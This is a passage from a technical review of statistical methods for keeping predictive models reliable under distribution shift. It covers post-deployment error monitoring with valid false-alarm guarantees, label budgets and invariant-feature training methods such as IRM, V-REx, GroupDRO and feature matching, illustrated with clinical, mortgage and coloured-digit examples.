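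A 5% setting can therefore mean quite different things. Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, monitors models that predict which mortgages borrowers will repay early, and uses both kinds of guarantee. At 5%, one of his tests has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. Another, which restarts every month, guarantees only that the mean time to a false alarm is at least 20 months. Even a long mean time doesn't ensure that early false alarms are rare. Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, constructs a rule that nearly always raises an alarm on the first case, but on rare occasions waits so long that the mean is still high.

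In practice nobody knows the model's original error rate exactly either. Podkopaev and Ramdas handle this with two bounds. They compute an upper bound on the original error from a fixed labelled sample, and a lower bound on the error since deployment that stays valid at every look. The alarm goes off when

lower bound on current error > upper bound on original error + tolerance.

If the true rise is within the tolerance, a false alarm can happen only when one of the two bounds is wrong, so giving each bound half of the 5% limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%. The test works for any loss with a known range, including the 0-or-1 loss for a wrong label, and for any kind of change in the data. In the paper's simulations, 1,000 labelled cases from before deployment left a margin of about 2.5 percentage points on the original error. With a tolerance of 5 points, the hospital's observed error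 would have to be at least 7.5 points above the error measured before deployment to set off the alarm.

When the data drift, the monitored error is the average since monitoring began. A model with an error rate of 15% over its first 1,000 cases would need 500 more at 30% before its average reached 20%, and a test would need still more cases to prove that it had. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) adds that monitors of this kind are valid for only one fixed model. Strictly speaking, a hospital that recalibrates its model every quarter starts a new test each time.

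### A change that does no harm

All these tests can target a rise in error, but many drift detectors test for any change in the data, even one that doesn't raise error. Cao illustrates the difference with models that predict income from American census data. The average inputs in Washington, DC, and in South Dakota differ from those in California by a similar amount, so a test that compared only the inputs would give similar results for both. Yet the error of a Californian model falls from 17.1% to 14.9% in Washington and rises to 27.8% in South Dakota.

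Podkopaev and Ramdas found something similar with images. They trained a network on clean handwritten digits and tested it on distorted ones. Only moving the digits within the image consistently reduced the network's performance, although this was arguably the mildest distortion to a human eye. They also tried conformal test martingales, which are betting tests for any departure from a stable data source. These behaved much the same under slow drift whether the drift was harmful or harmless.

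A rise in error doesn't always mean that the model needs repair. In the chest-pain example, the model's probabilities stayed correct after the retirement community opened, but older patients are harder to classify. If the model predicts a heart attack whenever the risk exceeds 50%, its error rate rises from 11.5% to 12.4%, and no refit on the same inputs could lower it. An error monitor with a tolerance of a few percentage points would not flag this rise, and neither would a calibration monitor, because the probabilities are still correct.

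Xu's mortgage study separately monitors the two changes that recalibration can repair, one in the intercept and one in the slope. The recalibration intercept changes every borrower's odds by the same factor, so once the number of early repayments in a month is known, the slope still affects which borrowers they are likely to be, but the intercept doesn't. Xu therefore tests the slope using which borrowers repaid early and the intercept using how many did. In data from 2016 to 2025, the intercept monitor raised an alarm in January 2018, both for a model retrained every year and for one left frozen. The slope stayed above the agreed minimum for both models. A more sensitive test detected a fall in the frozen model's slope in April 2018, so whether that model had a slope problem depends on how large a fall is acceptable.

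The same study suggests that most of the movement on a monthly chart of AUROC may have nothing to do with the model getting worse. With the slope held fixed, random draws from the actual loans reproduced 78% of the month-to-month variance in AUROC from 2004 to 2015, and 70% from 2016 on, for the model retrained yearly. The intervals around those figures are wide (57–100% and 48–100%).

### When the outcomes are missing

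Everything so far needs labels. Inputs are usually free and immediate, so it is tempting to monitor those instead, but they cannot reveal concept shift on their own. The proof takes two lines:

X is 0 or 1 with equal probability both before and after the shift, but the relationship between X and Y changes from Y = X to Y = 1 − X.

Suppose the relationship between X and Y changes so that a model that predicts Y = X goes from always right to always wrong, while the distribution of inputs stays the same. The distributions of the model's outputs and confidence also stay the same, so any rule that uses only inputs, outputs and confidence is as likely to raise an alarm before the change as after it. If that chance is 5% before the change, it is 5% after it, however much unlabelled data the rule uses.

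*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) confirms this in an experiment where pure concept shift moved none of its label-free measures. Detectors that work without labels rely on the assumption, described in *Time to Retrain?* (2024), that inputs and outcomes often change together. They sometimes do, as when the hospital's new troponin test nearly doubled the number of positive results, a change that would be easy to notice. Methods that estimate error without labels need similar assumptions.

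Late labels are less of a problem than missing ones. The test by Podkopaev and Ramdas remains valid when labels arrive late and in batches, but its alarm is delayed too. If an outcome takes 30 days to establish and a hospital sees 100 patients a week, more than 400 patients will get predictions from a broken model before the first relevant outcome is known.

If labels are available but expensive, the inputs can help decide when to collect them. Suppose the hospital reviews every hundredth case. A fault that starts just after a review goes unseen for 99 cases, and collecting the 110 labels from the betting example would take 11,000 cases. A better rule would review every case once the reviewed ones looked suspicious. Cao proves that even such a rule has a worst-case delay of about 1/b cases, on top of the time needed to gather evidence, where b is the share of cases it labels in normal times.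 (The result is for high alarm thresholds, and the preprint discloses that language models helped with the proofs.) A rule that also monitors the inputs can avoid this delay, but only when the harmful change shows up in them. A harmless shift in the inputs can also cause the rule to label nearly every case and exhaust the budget.

### A few labels and many predictions

Prediction-powered risk monitoring uses unlabelled cases to get more out of the labelled ones. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, have a second model guess the missing labels, then use the real labels to measure how far the guesses mislead. The estimate of the deployed model's error is

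(true error on labelled cases) + η · [(apparent error on unlabelled cases) − (apparent error on labelled cases)],

where "apparent" means judged against the second model's guesses, and η sets how much weight the guesses get.

For example, suppose the deployed model disagrees with the second model on 22% of the unlabelled cases and 20% of the labelled ones, and is wrong on 26% of the labelled ones. With η = 1, the estimated error is 26 + (22 − 20) = 28%. The estimate is higher than 26% because the unlabelled cases look slightly harder than the labelled ones happened to be.

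On average the two apparent errors are equal, because both groups of cases come from the same source. The bracket therefore averages zero however bad the guesses are, and the estimate is unbiased. Good guesses make the estimate less variable, and bad ones add noise. Zhang and colleagues choose η from earlier data to limit the noise, and use the estimate in the two-bound test in place of the plain average. The test still guarantees that if the average error since deployment never exceeds the original error plus the tolerance, the chance of ever raising an alarm stays below the chosen level. It does not guarantee how quickly a real fault will be detected.

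They call the guarantee assumption-free. It does hold regardless of the second model's quality and how the data change over time, but it assumes that the labelled cases at each step are a random sample of all cases at that step. In hospitals, they often aren't. If doctors order the confirming test mainly for patients who look ill, the labelled patients differ from the rest, the bracket no longer averages zero, and the guarantee fails. To avoid this, a hospital would have to pick patients for review at random, which costs money and may mean testing people who don't medically need it.

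Adding unlabelled data to labelled data has so far brought alarms forward only modestly. In one experiment, the researchers slowly added noise to photographs, with one labelled and 15 unlabelled images at each step. The average error passed the limit at step 600. Labels alone raised the alarm at about step 800 and the combined method at about step 760, while a method without labels never raised it. In another experiment, a language model answered questions that became too hard for it. The error passed the limit at step 280, and the combined method raised the alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 for labels alone. Stronger guessing models brought the alarm forward further, to about step 450 with the best one. The default setting allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, so a hospital that insisted on 5% would wait longer with either method.

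This is partly because the combined estimate has a wider range. A single case's error lies between 0 and 1, but with η = 1 the estimate can lie between −1 and 2. The bound must account for this, so the guesses must reduce the variance enough to compensate.

### Should valid tests be the standard?

In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that hospitals should replace occasional manual checks with formal hypothesis tests. They cite a review in which only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a post-deployment surveillance plan. They propose comparing data from before and after deployment, first to test for a change in the data, then to test for a drop in performance larger than a tolerance τ, and finally to search for the patients most affected.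 They call a method "statistically valid" if it has explicit guarantees on error rates under stated assumptions.

The case for stating error rates is strong, since it is hard to act on an alarm whose false-alarm rate is unknown. The case for the specific tests is weaker. They compare two fixed points in time, so a hospital that repeated them every week would need to correct for the inflation described above. Dolin and colleagues also reject conformal methods because these assume exchangeability (that the order of the cases carries no information), which they consider fragile in healthcare. But every test they list makes a stronger assumption, that the cases on each side of the comparison are independent and come from one fixed distribution.

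They list label efficiency as an advantage of hypothesis testing, but they also list the scarcity of labels as an open problem, and the scarcity matters more. Suppose a model was right 85% of the time before deployment. The table shows how many labelled cases a single one-sided test at the 5% level needs for an 80% chance of detecting a drop, if the original accuracy is known exactly.

| Tolerated drop (τ) | Accuracy really falls by 7 points | Accuracy really falls by 10 points |
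|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 180 | 90 |
| 2 points | 370 | 150 |
| 5 points | 2,500 | 420 |

The number of labels needed to detect a drop in performance depends on how far the drop exceeds the tolerated level. At ten minutes of a specialist's time per label, 2,500 labels take more than 400 hours. A hospital that can't spare that time could lower the tolerance so that it needs fewer labels, but then it would get alarms about drops that nobody needs to act on.

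Dolin and colleagues leave τ to the user, who should set it at what is clinically meaningful. No test can determine that value, and with a large τ, a monitor can satisfy every statistical requirement and raise no alarm while patients come to harm. Averaging makes this more likely because it can hide a large drop in a small group. If accuracy falls from 85% to 45% for one patient in twenty and stays the same for everyone else, overall accuracy drops by just 2 points, well inside a tolerance of 5. Dolin and colleagues recognize this danger and propose testing whether correct and incorrect predictions have moved among different kinds of patient. That could catch such a failure, but only one label in twenty would come from the affected patients, so a random sample would need 2,000 labels to include 100 of them.

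## How invariant-feature methods work

Invariant-feature methods are used before deployment, unlike monitoring, and compare the training environments with each other. They differ in what they require to stay the same across those environments.

### Testing every set of inputs

In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) search for stable relations by testing every possible set of inputs, including the empty set. For each set, they test whether the outcome has the same distribution given those inputs in every environment. They keep only the inputs that belong to every set that passes.

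Suppose the chest-pain data come from three hospitals. Hospital A matches the original training data, hospital B uses the new troponin test, and hospital C serves the retirement community, so 80% of its patients are over 70. The table shows the risk of a heart attack for one kind of patient, given each set of inputs.

| Inputs in the set | Patient | A | B | C | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | anyone | 20% | 20% | 26% | no |
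| Age | over 70 | 30% | 30% | 30% | yes |
| Troponin | positive | 67% | 44% | 74% | no |
| Both | over 70, positive | 77% | 58% | 77% | no |

Only age passes (the younger patients' risk is also the same at every hospital, at 10%), so the method returns age. Without hospital C, the empty set would pass as well, because A and B have the same overall rate of heart attacks. No input would then belong to every passing set, so the method would return nothing. It also returns nothing when there is only one environment.

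Age passes the invariance test because it is a cause of heart attacks, and the only one in this example. Peters and colleagues assume that a fixed mechanism produces the outcome from its direct causes plus random noise. A hospital can start treating older patients or change its laboratory test without altering that mechanism, so the risk given the causes stays the same. Troponin is an effect of a heart attack, so by Bayes' rule the risk given a troponin result depends on how often that result appears in patients with and without heart attacks. The new laboratory test changed those frequencies.

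The argument fails if an environment changes the mechanism. If heart attacks became half as common at every age in one hospital, all four sets would fail. The argument can also fail if the data leave out a direct cause, or if a hidden factor influences both the outcome and the inputs. Developers also must not define the environments by a consequence of the outcome. They could split one hospital's records by date of arrival, but not by the ward where patients ended up, because a heart attack affects which ward a patient goes to.

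The method can work on real data, such as the gene-knockout experiments that Peters and colleagues analyse. The activity of one gene, YMR321C, varied more when researchers had disabled other genes than when they had not, so the empty set failed. The difference was no longer significant given the activity of a second gene, YPL273W, so the set containing only that gene passed.

If each test rejects a stable set at most 5% of the time, the method has at most a 5% chance of returning any input that is not a direct cause. The method returns only the inputs that appear in every set that passes, so if the true set of causes passes, it returns only direct causes. Errors in the other tests do not affect this, so the guarantee needs no correction for the number of tests.

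But the guarantee is one-sided, like a monitor's limit on false alarms, and an empty answer always satisfies it. With few patients, the test also accepts unstable sets of inputs, so the intersection of the accepted sets shrinks. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) reports simulations in which the method rejected most inputs, including real causes. The search also becomes impractical as inputs are added, because twenty inputs already make about a million sets. The method doesn't work for photographs, since no single pixel has a stable relation to what the picture shows.

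### From a constraint to a penalty

Arjovsky and colleagues therefore learn the stable features instead of choosing among given ones. Their method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), splits the model into a representation Φ, which turns the raw inputs into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. Write Rₑ for the average loss in environment e. The problem then has two levels:

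minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w ∘ Φ) over Φ and w,

subject to: in every environment e, no other classifier w̄ makes Rₑ(w̄ ∘ Φ) smaller.

Under the constraint, no hospital could improve the model by refitting the classifier to its own patients. For the usual losses, this holds when patients with the same feature values have the same average outcome at every hospital.

That is less strict than the requirement of Peters and colleagues, who compare the whole distribution of the outcome. In one of Arjovsky and colleagues' examples, X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂, and the noise in Y has a variance of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. A regression on X₁ alone has a coefficient of 1 in both, so it satisfies the IRM constraint, but its errors are more spread out in the second environment and a test that compares them would reject it. A regression on both inputs gives X₁ and X₂ coefficients of 0.09 and 0.91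 in the first environment and 0.05 and 0.95 in the second. (For yes-or-no outcomes the two requirements coincide, because the average determines the whole distribution.)

Solving the two-level problem directly would mean refitting a classifier in every environment each time Φ changes. Arjovsky and colleagues replace the constraint with a penalty that grows as w moves away from the best classifier in each environment. The obvious penalty, the distance between the two classifiers, would prevent an optimiser that works in small steps from removing an unstable feature. If Φ shrinks the feature to a thousandth of its size, a refitted classifier multiplies it by a thousand to compensate. The distance therefore grows rapidly as the feature shrinks, and drops to zero only once the feature is gone.

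A better penalty is the square of the derivative of the loss in environment e with respect to w. If the loss is smooth, this derivative is zero when w is already the best classifier in e. The penalty shrinks smoothly as the model relies less on the unstable feature.

One redundancy remains. Doubling every feature and halving w leaves the predictions unchanged, so there is no need to learn both. Arjovsky and colleagues fix w at the number 1 and let Φ produce the whole prediction. The version that people use in practice is

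minimise Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ · (dRₑ(w · Φ)/dw at w = 1)² ] over Φ,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

For a yes-or-no outcome, Φ gives the logit, and multiplying it by w is logistic recalibration with a slope of w and no intercept. The penalty is zero when refitting the slope at each training hospital would give 1, so in practice IRM looks for a model that needs no slope correction in any training environment. This is weaker than the original constraint, because a model can have the right slope overall and still give wrong probabilities at particular scores. Even a truly invariant predictor need not be the best one. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) gives a simple case in which IRM favors an invariant predictor that does worse in new environments.

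### The coloured digits

Arjovsky and colleagues test IRM on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The task is to classify each digit as low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9), but they flip 25% of the labels at random, so shape predicts the label correctly 75% of the time. They then colour each digit red or green. Colour matches the label 80% of the time in the first training environment, 90% in the second and 10% in the test environment. The table shows the probability that the label is "high", given the digit's shape and colour.

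| What suggests "high" | First training environment | Second training environment | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape (colour unknown) | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Colour (shape unknown) | 80% | 90% | 10% |
| Shape and colour | 92% | 96% | 25% |
| Colour, while shape suggests "low" | 57% | 75% | 4% |

Ordinary training pools the two training environments, and colour predicts the label correctly for 85% of the pooled images. When colour and shape disagree, colour is right in 65% of cases, so the most accurate rule follows colour and ignores shape. That rule would be right for 10% of the test images. In the experiment, ordinary training reached 87.4% accuracy on the training images and 17.1% on the test images. The training accuracy is higher than any rule based on colour and shape could reach, presumably because the network memorised some images.

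With a large enough weight λ, the IRM penalty makes training favour shape over colour. Suppose a model uses only colour and gives a probability of 85%, which is a logit of 1.73. Refitting its slope would give 0.80 in the first environment and 1.27 in the second. At a slope of 1, the derivatives of the loss with respect to the slope are +0.087 and −0.087, so the penalty, which is the sum of their squares, is 0.015. A model that uses only shape gives a probability of 75%, needs a slope of 1 in both environments, and has no penalty. Using the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true label as the loss, the total over both environments is 0.85 for colour and 1.12 for shape. The colour model therefore has the lower penalised loss when λ is small, and the shape model has the lower one when λ exceeds about 19. A model that always answered 50% would also have no penalty, but its loss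 would be 1.39.

With IRM, the network reached 70.8% accuracy in training and 66.9% at test. A network given only greyscale images, which could not use colour, reached 73.5% and 73.0%. IRM should therefore keep working when an unstable relation changes, even if the change is much larger than the differences between training environments. It should fail if the relation it relies on changes, for instance if people began to label digits as odd or even.

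The comparison somewhat overstates the method's performance. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, repeated the experiment with the same settings and marked some results in their comparison as tuned on the test set. A hospital preparing a model for unknown future conditions has no such test set, and it may not know how to divide its data into environments. *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025) describes a method that learns the division along with the model.

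### Equal errors

Krueger and colleagues propose a simpler signal. If a model relies on a relation that varies, its error will usually vary as well. Their method, variance risk extrapolation (V-REx), penalises that variation directly:

minimise Σₑ Rₑ + β · Var(R₁, …, Rₘ),

where m is the number of environments and β sets the strength of the penalty. On the coloured digits, a rule based on colour is wrong 20% of the time in one training environment and 10% in the other, while a rule based on shape is wrong 25% of the time in both. A large β favours shape, accepting a higher error in training in return for an equal one. V-REx reached 71.5% in training and 68.7% at test, about the same as IRM.

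The two methods differ more when the frequency of inputs also changes between environments. Krueger and colleagues made new versions of the task in which the training environments also had different proportions of labels, digits or shades of colour. In the harder versions, they tried 340 random settings of each method. IRM never exceeded 50% test accuracy, while V-REx did so in 4.4%, 23.7% and 2.0% of trials, depending on the version. Someone who had to choose a V-REx setting in advance would therefore probably still fall short of 50%.

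V-REx should still work under a stronger version of a shift that already separates the training environments, provided that cases are equally hard to predict in every environment. It should fail when the amount of unavoidable error differs between training environments. For example, V-REx would penalise the original chest-pain model for its slightly higher error rate at hospital C, even though the model's probabilities are correct there. In simulations where the noise in the outcome varied between environments, Krueger and colleagues found that V-REx performed poorly and IRM performed better.

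### The worst-off environment

Group distributionally robust optimisation (GroupDRO) also works with the errors in each environment, but it doesn't look for an invariant relation. It minimises the largest of them:

minimise maxₑ Rₑ(Φ) over Φ.

GroupDRO protects against any change in the mix of training environments. The error on a mixture is a weighted average of the errors in its parts, so a model that is wrong for 10% of patients at one hospital and 14% at another is wrong for at most 14% of any combination of the two. A model trained with GroupDRO should therefore still work after a merger that sends it many more patients from the hospital where its error rate is highest.

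GroupDRO should fail when the relation between colour and label is reversed. On the coloured digits, the worst training error is 20% for colour and 25% for shape, so GroupDRO prefers colour. In the experiment by Krueger and colleagues, its accuracy was 88.9% in training and 22.3% at test. Weighting the two environments differently would not help, because colour predicts the label better than shape in both. Arjovsky and colleagues make the more general point that, under mild assumptions, a GroupDRO solution satisfies the same first-order conditions as ordinary training with some set of weights on the environments.

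Another problem is that large neural networks can fit every training case perfectly, which leaves no training error in any group and so no worst group to improve. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, solved this by penalising large weights more heavily than usual or by stopping training early. Accuracy in the worst group then rose by 10 to 40 percentage points on one language task and two image tasks.

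### Matching the distribution of features

The remaining methods compare features between domains without using outcome labels. They come from domain adaptation, where often only one domain has labels, but developers can also apply them across several training domains. A network turns the inputs into features, and training penalises differences between domains in how those features are distributed. Developers hope that a classifier that works on the features in one domain will also work in another where the features are distributed the same way.

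Correlation alignment (CORAL) compares covariances, which describe how much each feature varies and how pairs of features vary together. *A Survey of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Visual Recognition* (2021) gives the penalty as

(1/4d²) · ‖C₁ − C₂‖²,

where d is the number of features, C₁ and C₂ are the covariance matrices in the two domains, and the double bars mean the sum of the squared differences between their entries. Covariances leave out a good deal. If a feature were ten units higher for every patient in one domain, for example, its covariances would be unchanged and this penalty would not register the difference.

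Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can compare whole distributions. It uses a function k that measures how similar two cases are, often close to 1 for nearly identical features and close to 0 for very different ones:

MMD² = E[k(z, z′)] + E[k(u, u′)] − 2 · E[k(z, u)].

Here z and z′ are the features of two random cases from one domain, and u and u′ are the features of two random cases from the other. The result is positive if cases resemble others from their own domain more than they resemble cases from the other domain. With a suitable k, it is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

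Adversarial training has no fixed formula for the difference. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell from the features which domain a case came from. The first network learns to predict the outcome while making the discriminator fail, so it minimises

(loss on the outcome) − μ · (discriminator's loss),

where μ sets the balance between the two aims. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, describe this as a two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss.

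All three methods should still work after a change that alters how the inputs look but is unrelated to the outcome. If a new scanner makes every X-ray darker and the patients are otherwise the same, features that don't depend on brightness will match across scanners and still predict disease. CORAL can correct for such a change only if the change affects the covariances.

They should not survive a difference in outcome rates. Suppose that 50% of patients have a disease in the first domain and 90% in the second, but sick patients look the same in both, and so do healthy ones. A perfect classifier from the first domain would also be perfect in the second. But if training forces the features to have the same distribution in both, the predictions must have the same distribution too. A model that correctly flags 50% of patients in the first domain will flag 50% in the second, where 90% are sick,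 so it must miss at least 40% of all patients there. (Arjovsky and colleagues use this example and say that accuracy would be at most 20%, but the arithmetic allows up to 60%.)

The same reasoning applies to any pair of rates. Let q be the share of patients whom the model flags, which perfect matching makes equal in both domains, and let π₁ and π₂ be the outcome rates. The error rate is at least |q − π₁| in the first domain and at least |q − π₂| in the second, so

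error₁ + error₂ ≥ |π₁ − π₂|.

No choice of q avoids this problem, and neither does more data. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls methods that aim to match features across domains and keep error low in the labelled domain "fundamentally flawed" when outcome rates differ between domains.

In the chest-pain example, the original model is correct at both hospital A and hospital C and needs no change, but matching would remove the best input. Hospital C has more patients over 70, so any feature that depends on age has a different distribution at the two hospitals. Troponin results also differ, with 24% positive at A and 28% at C. Only a feature with the same value for every patient matches exactly.

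A partial remedy is to match the features separately among patients with the outcome and among those without it. This removes the problem with outcome rates and would work on the coloured digits, where shape has the same distribution for each label in every environment. But it fails when the mix of patients within a group differs between hospitals. Among patients with heart attacks, 75% are over 70 at hospital A and 92% at hospital C, so this method would also discard age.

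Matching can do harm even when outcome rates are equal, because it can give cases with different outcomes the same features. Zhao and colleagues construct an example with one input. In the first domain, the input lies between −1 and 0, and cases above −0.5 have the outcome. In the second, it lies between 1 and 2, and cases below 1.5 have the outcome. The rule that every case between −0.5 and 1.5 has the outcome is right in both domains. But if the network adds 1 to the inputs in the first domain and subtracts 1 in the second, the features match perfectly, with both domains spread evenly between 0 and 1. A case with a value of 0.8 then has the outcome if it comes from the first domain but not if it comes from the second. Any classifier that uses these features and is right about every case in the first domain is therefore wrong about every case in the second.

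### Raising the penalty

In every method that adds a penalty, the developer has to choose its strength, and the effect of raising it depends on the method. Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, trained small models on artificial data that contained stable features, unstable features and noise. Matching the average features, or the averages and covariances together, removed the unstable features completely once the penalty was strong enough. V-REx and matching covariances alone shrank them gradually as the penalty rose. IRM did not improve steadily, and GroupDRO left some of the unstable features in place even at stronger settings. The results of adversarial training varied with the random starting point.

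Stronger penalties also damaged the stable features, and the damage began at weaker penalties with 256 cases per environment than with 8,192. In small samples, chance makes a stable relation look different from one hospital to the next, and the method penalizes that difference as if it were real. Wang and colleagues also tested an artificial case in which two features were unstable separately but stable in combination. None of the standard methods consistently kept the combination while suppressing the truly unstable feature.

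## What has been proved about learning invariant features

A penalty can only remove a feature whose relation to the outcome visibly differs between the training environments. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, work out how many environments IRM needs for this. In their setting, each case has a yes-or-no outcome, some invariant features and some spurious ones. Every feature follows a normal distribution whose mean depends on the outcome. These distributions are the same in every environment for invariant features but vary for spurious ones. The model's inputs mix the features in a way that can in principle be undone. Each environment supplies unlimited data, so the failures are not due to sampling error.

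### Fewer environments than spurious features

If both the mixture and the model are linear, the result depends on a count. With more environments than spurious features, the IRM solution uses only invariant features, except in rare coincidences. With as many environments as spurious features, or fewer, the best IRM solution uses spurious ones. (This half of the theorem assumes that no environment's means are a weighted sum of the others'.)

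Suppose a model reads chest X-rays from hospitals A and B, where half the patients are sick. The table shows each feature's mean among sick patients, in standard deviations. The mean among healthy patients is the same number with the opposite sign.

| Feature | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C (new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow on the lung | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Brightness of the image | 1 | 0 | −1 |
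| Contrast of the image | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Brightness + contrast | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Brightness predicts disease only at A and contrast only at B, so neither is stable. But their sum has the same relation to disease at both hospitals, so it satisfies the IRM constraint. A model that uses the shadow and the sum is right for 81% of patients at A and B, compared with 69% for the shadow alone, so IRM selects it. At hospital C it is right for only 39%, while the shadow alone is still right for 69%. A model that used only the sum would also satisfy the constraint and be more accurate than the shadow in training, at 76%, but it would be right for only 24% of patients at C.

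Training on hospital C as well would solve the problem. Among sick patients, a weighted sum a · brightness + b · contrast has a mean of a at hospital A, b at B and −a at C, which are equal only if both weights are zero. A third hospital where both features had a mean of 0.5 would not help, because the mean of brightness + contrast would be 1 there, as it is at A and B. Each environment that differs in a new way rules out one more independent combination of spurious features. With 100 spurious features and five environments, 96 independent combinations still satisfy the constraint.

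### Patients unlike the training patients

For nonlinear models such as neural networks, the number of training environments alone no longer guarantees that a model will rely only on invariant features. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove this by constructing a model that looks invariant in training. They draw a ball around the mean of the spurious features for each outcome in each training environment. The model uses only invariant features inside these balls, and outside them it uses every feature, as an ordinarily trained model would.

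With 100 spurious features, each with a standard deviation of 1, a typical training case lies about 10 units from the mean of its environment. By the theorem's bound, fewer than 4 in a million training cases lie more than 14 units away, so balls of that radius around the means contain nearly all of them and the IRM penalty is almost zero. At a new hospital where the mean of every spurious feature is two standard deviations from its mean in any training environment, patients are centred at least 20 units from the centre of every ball. Practically all of them fall outside the balls, where the model behaves like one from ordinary training. If the spurious relations are also reversed strongly enough, the model is wrong for about 97% of patients or more.

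Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that in this setting IRM does not fundamentally improve on ordinary training, and they extend the results to related methods, including the penalty on unequal errors. That conclusion is stronger than the theorem, which shows that a bad model with a tiny penalty exists, but not that training would find it. The theorem does show that a low penalty is poor evidence of invariance, since developers would need an enormous sample to see any case on which the bad model and a truly invariant one differ.

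### The penalty that people use in practice

The failures so far came from the training environments. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* gives an example in which the environments are adequate and the ideal IRM problem has the right solution, but the practical penalty leads to a different one. The example is a simplified version of the coloured digits. Shape matches the label 90% of the time in every environment, while colour matches it 80% and 75% of the time in the two training environments and 10% of the time in the test environment. Every model in the table predicts the label that the shape suggests. The percentages in the table are the probabilities that this label is correct.

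| | Shape and colour agree | Shape and colour disagree | Loss in the test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97% | 72% | 0.28 |
| Ideal IRM | 90% | 90% | 0.18 |
| Practical IRM | 98% | 65% | 0.38 |
| Truth, first training environment | 97% | 69% | |
| Truth, second training environment | 96% | 75% | |
| Truth, test environment | 50% | 99% | |

(The loss is half the squared error, with labels coded as −1 and 1. Always answering 50% would give 0.50.)

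The practical version relies on colour even more than ordinary training does. In both training environments, the model is slightly too confident when shape and colour agree and not confident enough when they disagree. The two errors cancel exactly, so the best multiplier for its predictions is 1 and the penalty is zero.

Raising the penalty makes the model rely more on colour. The practical version of IRM would choose the same model however many training environments were added, as long as colour matched the label more than 72% of the time in each new one. When the researchers trained neural networks on real coloured digits with these settings, IRM did about as badly as ordinary training, although the theory predicts it would do worse.

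Enforcing the multiplier condition exactly also causes trouble, because samples are never exactly alike. In another example, shape is wrong 25% of the time in three environments. The researchers imitated sampling error by changing this to 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1%, with similar small changes for colour. The only model that then met the condition in all three environments always answered 50%. A moderate penalty tolerates such differences, but there is no established way to choose its strength.

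A relation that is invariant in training may also fail later. The same paper proves that when environments vary along a continuous scale, such as time, a relation can hold throughout the first quarter of the scale and then fail, so even infinitely many training environments from that quarter would not reveal the failure. It also proves that two environments are nearly always enough for the ideal version if the inputs take finitely many values and the distribution changes analytically, meaning so smoothly that any short stretch of the curve determines the rest. Gradual ageing of a population might come close to meeting this smoothness condition, but a laboratory's switch to a new test does not.

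### Calibration in every domain

The practical penalty failed because it summarised each environment in one number. Comparing predicted with observed frequencies at every score would have exposed the model, since 65% is too low in both training environments. Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, build a theory on this comparison. They call a classifier f calibrated on the training domains if

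P(Y = 1 | f(X) = a, domain e) = a

for every score a that it gives and every training domain e. They call it invariant if the left-hand side is the same in every domain, whatever its value.

A classifier that is calibrated in every domain is also invariant, because the observed frequency at each score a equals a in every domain. Conversely, an invariant classifier f can be calibrated in every domain with a single recalibration, which replaces each score a with g(a), the observed frequency that all the domains share at that score. This recalibration does not increase the squared error in any domain.

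Both responses to domain shift can use g. A hospital that recalibrates after deployment fits g to its own recent outcomes. Before deployment, a developer can fit g separately at each training hospital and compare the curves. If patients with a score of 0.9 are ill 85% of the time at one hospital and 95% at another, no single g can be right for both, and the model probably relies on something unstable. For the three chest-pain hospitals, a developer who made this comparison would reject the original model, because one hospital uses the new troponin test, and accept the model that uses only age.

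If the outcome is equally common in every domain, a model that gives everyone the average risk is perfectly calibrated in all of them, but it is useless because it gives high-risk and low-risk people the same prediction. Calibration must therefore be combined with a measure of accuracy.

A classifier that is invariant across the training domains can still use spurious features. To rule this out, Wald and colleagues assume normally distributed features and a linear classifier, much as in the linear theorem on IRM. They prove that if there are more than twice as many training domains as spurious features, and the domains are not arranged in a special way, a classifier calibrated in all of them gives every spurious feature a weight of zero and is also calibrated in every other domain of the same kind. A similar theorem applies to predicting a number when the frequency of causal inputs also varies.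 It requires more training domains than spurious features, and at least three more training domains than causal features.

They also assume no hidden variables and no direct effect of the domain on the outcome. Pure label shift breaks the second assumption. Even the age-only model then fails the comparison, although a new intercept at the affected hospital would fix the model. Curves that differ between hospitals can therefore mean either that the model uses a bad feature or that each hospital needs its own recalibration.

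Wald and colleagues offer three ways to apply the idea. The simplest is to train several models and choose the one with the lowest calibration error averaged over the training domains. Developers can also adjust a trained model with a form of isotonic regression designed for several domains. The most involved, Calibration Loss Over Environments (CLOvE), adds a penalty for miscalibration in each domain to the usual training loss.

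### When the best answer depends on the domain

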